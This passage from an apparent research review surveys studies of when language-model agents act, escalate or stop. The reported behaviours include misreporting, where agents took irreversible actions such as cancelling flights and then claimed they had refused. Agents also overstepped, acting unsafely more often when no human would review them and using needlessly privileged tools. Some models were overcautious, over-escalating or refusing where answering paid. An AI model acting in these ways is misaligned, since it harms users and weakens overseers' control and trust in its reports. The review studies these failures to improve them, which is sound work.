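The share of risky runs fell from 86% to 31%, a reduction of 64%. If we treat that reduction as the verifier's catch rate, it would be just enough to justify deleting the customer records, provided the verifier blocked no more than 5% of correct calls. The tests didn't measure how many correct calls it blocked. The result also suggests that a verifier can share the agent's model when it is meant to catch risks that the model recognises but overlooks while working on a task. It is much less likely to catch a mistaken belief, such as the wrong meaning of "old".

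### Agents that follow a tool without weighing its answer

A second opinion also adds little if the agent simply adopts it. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a model that classifies items using the links between them. The agents had to assign scientific papers to one of 40 subjects using the papers' text and citations. An agent running Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the tool for 98% to 99% of papers. The tool also provided a score that flagged answers likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the agent read only the predicted subject.

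The agent lost accuracy where better evidence existed. The table groups papers by how many of their linked papers share their subject.

| Linked papers with the same subject | Agent with the network | Agent that looks up linked papers' subjects | Agent with no tool | Best of the three in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
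| 70% or more | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

In the last group, looking up the subjects of linked papers was ten points more accurate than following the network. But Wang and Vemuri gave the lookup tool to a separate agent, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent with both tools would have done. The only alternative for the agent with the network was its own reasoning, which was less accurate than the network in every group. The instructions also told agents to consult their tools before answering.

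Following the tool was therefore a reasonable policy on average, and the loss came from failing to spot the exceptions. Larger Qwen models were no better at spotting them. Their agreement with the network rose from 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time, but they were less accurate than the network alone. They classified 32% and 36% of papers correctly, compared with its 49%.

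Wang and Vemuri also tried a gate that used the lookup agent's answer when more than 40% of the linked papers with known subjects had the same subject. It raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the last group but reduced it in the other two, so overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. Their best method, which used the network's confidence and three other signals, recovered at most a third of the gap between following the network and choosing the best answer in hindsight.

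## How closely language-model agents follow these rules

In most of the systems described so far, a program outside the model compares an estimated risk with a threshold. Without such a program, the model itself must estimate its chance of error, weigh that chance against the consequences, and act on the result. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found failures at each step.

### The thresholds models use by default

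*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predicting choices that people had already made: whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a comment toxic, whether a hotel guest canceled, and which of two films a viewer preferred. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a person.

A wrong prediction costs L, escalating costs c, and a correct prediction costs nothing, so u = 0. The person is always right, because the correct answer is whatever people had decided. The model should therefore act when pL is less than c, which means that its chance of being right must be above

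1 − c/L.

To find the thresholds that models actually use, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave them a hint about how predictable each case was. In one hint, they told the models that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating the share of cases it escalated to the accuracy in the hint. The implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation. The last column below converts this threshold into the ratio of L to c that would justify it.

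| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied L/c |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line never falls to 50%. According to that line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right.

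These prompts didn't specify how bad an error was relative to an escalation, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would unintentionally go from treating an error as 11 times as bad as an escalation to treating it as about twice as bad. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Several models were also more erratic than the fitted line shows, escalating more often at some higher accuracies than at lower ones.

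### What happens when the prompt states the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding. The table gives the share of correct decisions at this ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
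| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved substantially only with both changes, while each change alone helped GPT-5-mini. Neither model could determine the intended ratio when the prompt omitted it, so low scores in those rows aren't evidence of poor judgment. The fairer comparison is between the two rows in which the prompt stated the ratio, where more reasoning added 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. The reasoning runs used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

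Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that convert the accuracy given in the hint to an error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The training covered cost ratios from 2 to 50 and every task except the film task, one of the four. The model then made the correct decision 98% to 100% of the time, including on the film task.

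Without the hint, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84% on the two tasks tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At very low or very high cost ratios, such a guess rarely changes the decision. At a ratio of 2, acting is right whenever accuracy is above 50%. But at a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, only 48% to 68% of decisions were correct. Fine-tuning had taught the model to compare costs but not to estimate its own chance of error.

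### Consistent choices based on inflated estimates

Researchers can't tell from an agent's choices alone whether its errors come from its threshold or its probability estimate. An agent that overstates its chance of success by 20 percentage points and acts only when it estimates at least an 80% chance will act in the same cases as a calibrated agent with a 60% threshold. To separate the two errors, researchers must either give the model the probability, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did, or ask the model for its own estimate.

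In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. Before accepting or declining, the model had to state its chance of success. Because the gain u and the loss L are both $1, it should accept when that chance is above 50%.

The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining every one, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. All the models overestimated their chance of success, even after seeing the results of earlier contracts.

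Some models learned to decline more often. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made roughly zero profit. The more successful models improved mostly by becoming more cautious, since they got only slightly better at telling feasible contracts from infeasible ones.

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether each model's choices fitted its own stated probabilities. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and found the probability threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group. Nearly all the decisions fell on the expected side of the threshold. The choices were also consistent with those of a risk-averse agent maximising expected utility. This risk aversion partly offset the models' overconfidence by raising the stated chance of success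 at which they accepted.

The test is lenient, though, because the researchers fitted the thresholds after seeing the choices, and a very low threshold will fit any model that accepts almost everything. The stakes were also $1 on each side, which makes the correct threshold 50%, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would handle a loss 40 times as large as the benefit.

Models' estimates of their chance of success did not reliably improve as they worked on a task. In a separate experiment, ten models tried to fix software problems and updated their estimates after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. An agent that asks for help when its estimated risk crosses a threshold could therefore become less likely to ask as a task goes wrong.

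### Answering under a stated penalty

Models show a different weakness when wrong answers carry larger penalties. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous conference submission, gave models multiple-choice questions and stated the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Refusing scored 0. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses eight, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 8/9, or about 89%.

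On difficult science questions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused only 5% to 22% of the time at this penalty. Their scores imply that they got only a little over half the questions right when they had to answer. They refused only 6% to 42% of the time even when a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise their scores.

The researchers read 100 of the written explanations and found an expected-value calculation in only four, all of them correct. In one of the others, the model reported 95% confidence but concluded that the penalty of eight outweighed the possible gain. The expected value of answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so the model was too cautious.

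The models could calculate expected value when that was the whole task. When the researchers replaced the questions with a choice among four boxes, one of which held a prize, 95 of 100 explanations included an expected-value calculation. The models refused to open a box at least 93% of the time when doing so was a losing bet. Unlike the questions, the gamble has an obvious probability, so the model doesn't have to judge its own knowledge.

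Splitting the work into three requests helped. The model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to submit the answer. The table gives average scores across six models with a penalty of eight. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty stated in the prompt | −0.36 | −0.57 | −3.47 |
| Three steps in one request | −0.39 | −0.60 | −3.43 |
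| Three separate requests | 0.01 | −0.16 | −1.31 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with separate requests, the models did worse than always refusing on two of the three sets of questions. As with MICE at high risk, most of the benefit came from stopping harmful attempts. Separate requests lowered the average score when the penalty was small enough to make a random guess worthwhile, because the models sometimes refused.

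Much of the remaining loss probably comes from poor confidence estimates. In one comparison, the researchers gave the confidence step either the answer alone or the answer with the model's reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning improved calibration and raised the final score in 10 of 12 cases.

Barkan and colleagues' more favourable result is compatible with this one. Their prompt asked for a probability just before a decision with equal stakes, which made the comparison easy. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* shows that stating a probability isn't enough when the penalty is larger, since its single three-step request also asked for one. Both studies used older models. The two reasoning models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also scored higher with separate requests.

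### Stopping when a tool call should not run

When an agent uses tools, the reason to stop may appear only partway through a task, a difficulty that these tests leave out. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ only in one detail, which makes the second task unsafe or impossible to do correctly. In one case, the user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy, but the official register lists the 2025 version as approved.

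An agent passes a pair of tasks only if it goes ahead with the first and stops on the second, either by refusing or by asking the user. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. Seventeen models available by May 2026 averaged 45.7%.

| Model | Went ahead when it should | Stopped when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
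| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models are tied on pairs passed but suit different jobs. If both kinds of task are equally common and every failure to stop loses L, then for every two tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro is worth 0.905u − 0.346L and Claude Opus 4.7 is worth 0.765u − 0.210L. Opus is the better choice once L is slightly more than u. This calculation overstates the harm from both models, because some agents counted as failing to stop had changed nothing and had gone quiet without explaining why.

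If agents took account of L, they should be more reluctant to make a call that changes something than to write a report. Liu and colleagues found that agents stopped correctly at nearly the same rate on both kinds of task, 58.5% for those that would change something and 61.8% for those that only asked for information. This isn't a direct test of whether agents respond to L, because the two groups contained different tasks and a misleading report can also do serious harm. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a threshold that falls sharply for irreversible actions.

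In the worst failures, the agent took an irreversible action or delivered the result, then said that it had refused. This happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have stopped. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

### When there is no safe way to do what the user asked

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests one decision at a time. It uses 157 records of agents running into risks during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The researchers cut off each record at or before the risky step and had a model write the next thought and action. They also varied each record, for a total of 1,249 test items. For example, a request to shut down a computer at midnight becomes much riskier if the computer runs an intensive-care monitor.

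In some versions, the agent could do what the user wanted without causing the harm. In others it couldn't, so it had to ask, warn, refuse or suggest something else. The table gives the percentage of actions that were unsafe.

| Models | Safe way available | No safe way available |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5–7% | 27–40% |
| General open-weight models | 12–22% | 58–83% |

All 20 models took unsafe actions more often when there was no safe way to finish the task. The same was true among the 408 pairs that the researchers matched directly. Agents are therefore much better at choosing a safe way to finish a task than at leaving it unfinished. An evaluation that always includes a safe way to finish would miss most of these failures.

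Removing human oversight had a particularly large effect. In 45 of 86 cases where a model had acted safely in the original situation, it acted unsafely when nobody would review the action before it took effect. Increasing the number of people or items affected had the same result in only 14 of 78 cases. An agent should instead be more cautious without review, because fewer mistakes get caught and the expected loss rises.

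In one example of reduced oversight, the user had authorised the agent in advance to share customer data outside the company and then become unavailable. A model could reasonably read that as permission, so the change does more than remove a safeguard. Because the measure counts only changes from safe to unsafe, it also includes some that would have happened by chance if the model had tried again. The figure for scale is much lower, which suggests that chance doesn't account for most of the effect.

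A panel of three language models decided which actions were unsafe. In a validation test, a larger panel's majority view matched human judgments on action safety 79% of the time. Individual judgments could therefore often be wrong, but the gaps in the table are large.

### Noticing a problem and carrying on

These failures could mean that agents don't recognise the danger, or that they recognise it and act anyway. In AURA-Eval, agents that acted unsafely most often showed no recognition of the risk in their thoughts before taking the requested action. Models generally acted more safely when their thoughts described the danger. But even when Llama-3.1-8B spelled out the likely consequences, about half of its actions were unsafe. Agents in the August 2025 study similarly took risks that they could identify when asked.

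AgentAbstain reports that, among failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, the agent had already received it in a tool result 74% of the time. The information was available in those cases, but the model may not have understood what it meant.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' judgments of search results separately from their actions. Each agent could use a search tool and had up to eight actions to answer a question. In some runs, the researchers made the tool return paragraphs about unrelated topics. After each result, they asked the model whether the result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't affect what the agent did next.

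The models called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. After five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of the questions and kept searching on the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

A wrong answer scored the same as no answer, so L was 0 and the agent had nothing to lose by answering before it ran out of actions. Continuing to search before then can make sense if the tool might recover or if an answer from memory might be wrong. The original prompt didn't mention the scoring rule or the limit on actions. When the researchers added both, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer, and waited twice as long when the limit doubled.

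Zhang and colleagues tested whether accumulated evidence affected stopping by comparing agents at the same step. They took the probability of answering when every result so far had looked useless and subtracted the probability when only the recent results had. A positive difference would mean that a longer run of useless results made the agent more likely to stop. The difference was between −0.11 and −0.02 for the four open models, and it stayed negative for the three smaller models when the prompt showed a running count of useless results.

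Writing the stopping rule into the prompt made two of the four open models follow it partly, with differences of 0.08 and 0.09. Enforcing the rule in software, which forced the agent to answer after five useless results, raised the difference to between 0.33 and 0.37. It also increased the share of questions answered correctly by three to ten percentage points for all four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence on its own, but it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it.

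This is the clearest evidence that models fail to act on their own judgments, because their assessments were accurate and forcing them to act on those assessments improved the results. However, the evidence comes from harmless searches, mostly with small models, and an agent that searches too long might still hesitate before deleting a database.

### Instructions to stop

A firm instruction can change some agents' behaviour without any new software. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks where the user's request left out something important. In one, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses.

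Telling agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the Bitcoin task, an agent with this prompt noticed the ambiguity and sent the money to the first address anyway. A stronger prompt said that the agent must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, but the effect varied greatly between models:

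| Model | Safety, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

An instruction to quit unless harm is impossible puts the threshold near 0, as if L were unlimited. The prompt softened this with an instruction to continue if the agent could take a definitely safe action or safely gather more information, but it still made no distinction between a small mistake and a catastrophe.

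The test also favoured quitting. Every task contained a hidden risk, and an agent that made no risky call got full marks for safety. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't include ordinary, clear requests, so the small loss of helpfulness doesn't show how much useful work the same prompt would prevent in normal use.

### Needlessly powerful tools

Even when an agent is right to act, it can take an unnecessary risk by choosing a more powerful tool than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench to measure this. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, all meant to be capable of the task. The benchmark records how often agents use the more powerful tools and how far they explore the ordinary ones first.

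Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents choose badly because they don't know how powerful each tool is. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, with and without each tool's privilege level in its description. The labels reduced the use of needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, half the original rate. Irrelevant labels in the same format didn't help, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege.

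On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the agent had tried the ordinary ones. That can be reasonable, since a failed call suggests the ordinary tools may not work, and the agent can't know that the designers meant them to be enough. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better. With both the labels and the instruction, seven of the eight models completed more scenarios without a risky tool, and the best result rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

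### Whether models multiply usefulness by safety

Some of these errors look like the result of ranking tools by the product u(1 − p). This score ignores L, so an agent using it would have no preference between an ordinary tool and a powerful one that were equally useful and reliable. The agent would also be no more careful with calls that change something than with calls that only read.

But other explanations fit equally well. The agent may never have estimated the risk, may have underestimated it, or may have learned in training to finish whatever it starts. Some results also suggest that the score does not ignore L completely. Models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* generally refused more often as the penalty rose, and GPT-5-mini made better decisions when the prompt stated the penalty for an error.

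None of these studies tests whether a model multiplies usefulness by safety internally. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* comes closest, but it examined written explanations, which may not describe how the model reached its choice. Barkan and colleagues' contracts can't show which rule the model used because the stakes never changed. Expected utility and a product score with a suitable cut-off would both lead the model to accept whenever its estimated chance of success was high enough.

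An experiment could distinguish the two rules by changing the benefits but not the losses. With a 5% chance of error, archiving the customer records has an expected utility of 7.1 and deleting them −10.5. If both benefits were 20 times as large, these values would be 151.5 and 170, so an agent that maximised expected utility would switch to deleting. An agent that multiplied usefulness by a fixed safety score would get a product 20 times as large for both tools, so it would still rank them in the same order. An agent that switched could not be using such a product, but one that didn't switch might be using it or might just avoid permanent deletions.

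Even a clear result would show what the agent chooses, not how it computes the choice. MICE doesn't show this either, because it uses a separate program to decide. To test whether the model itself multiplies usefulness by a safety score that reflects the severity of a possible loss, researchers would have to find where it represents severity, alter that representation and measure the effect on its choices. If the model does multiply them, the effect should be larger for more useful actions. If it maximises expected utility instead, the effect should depend on the chance of error but not on usefulness.
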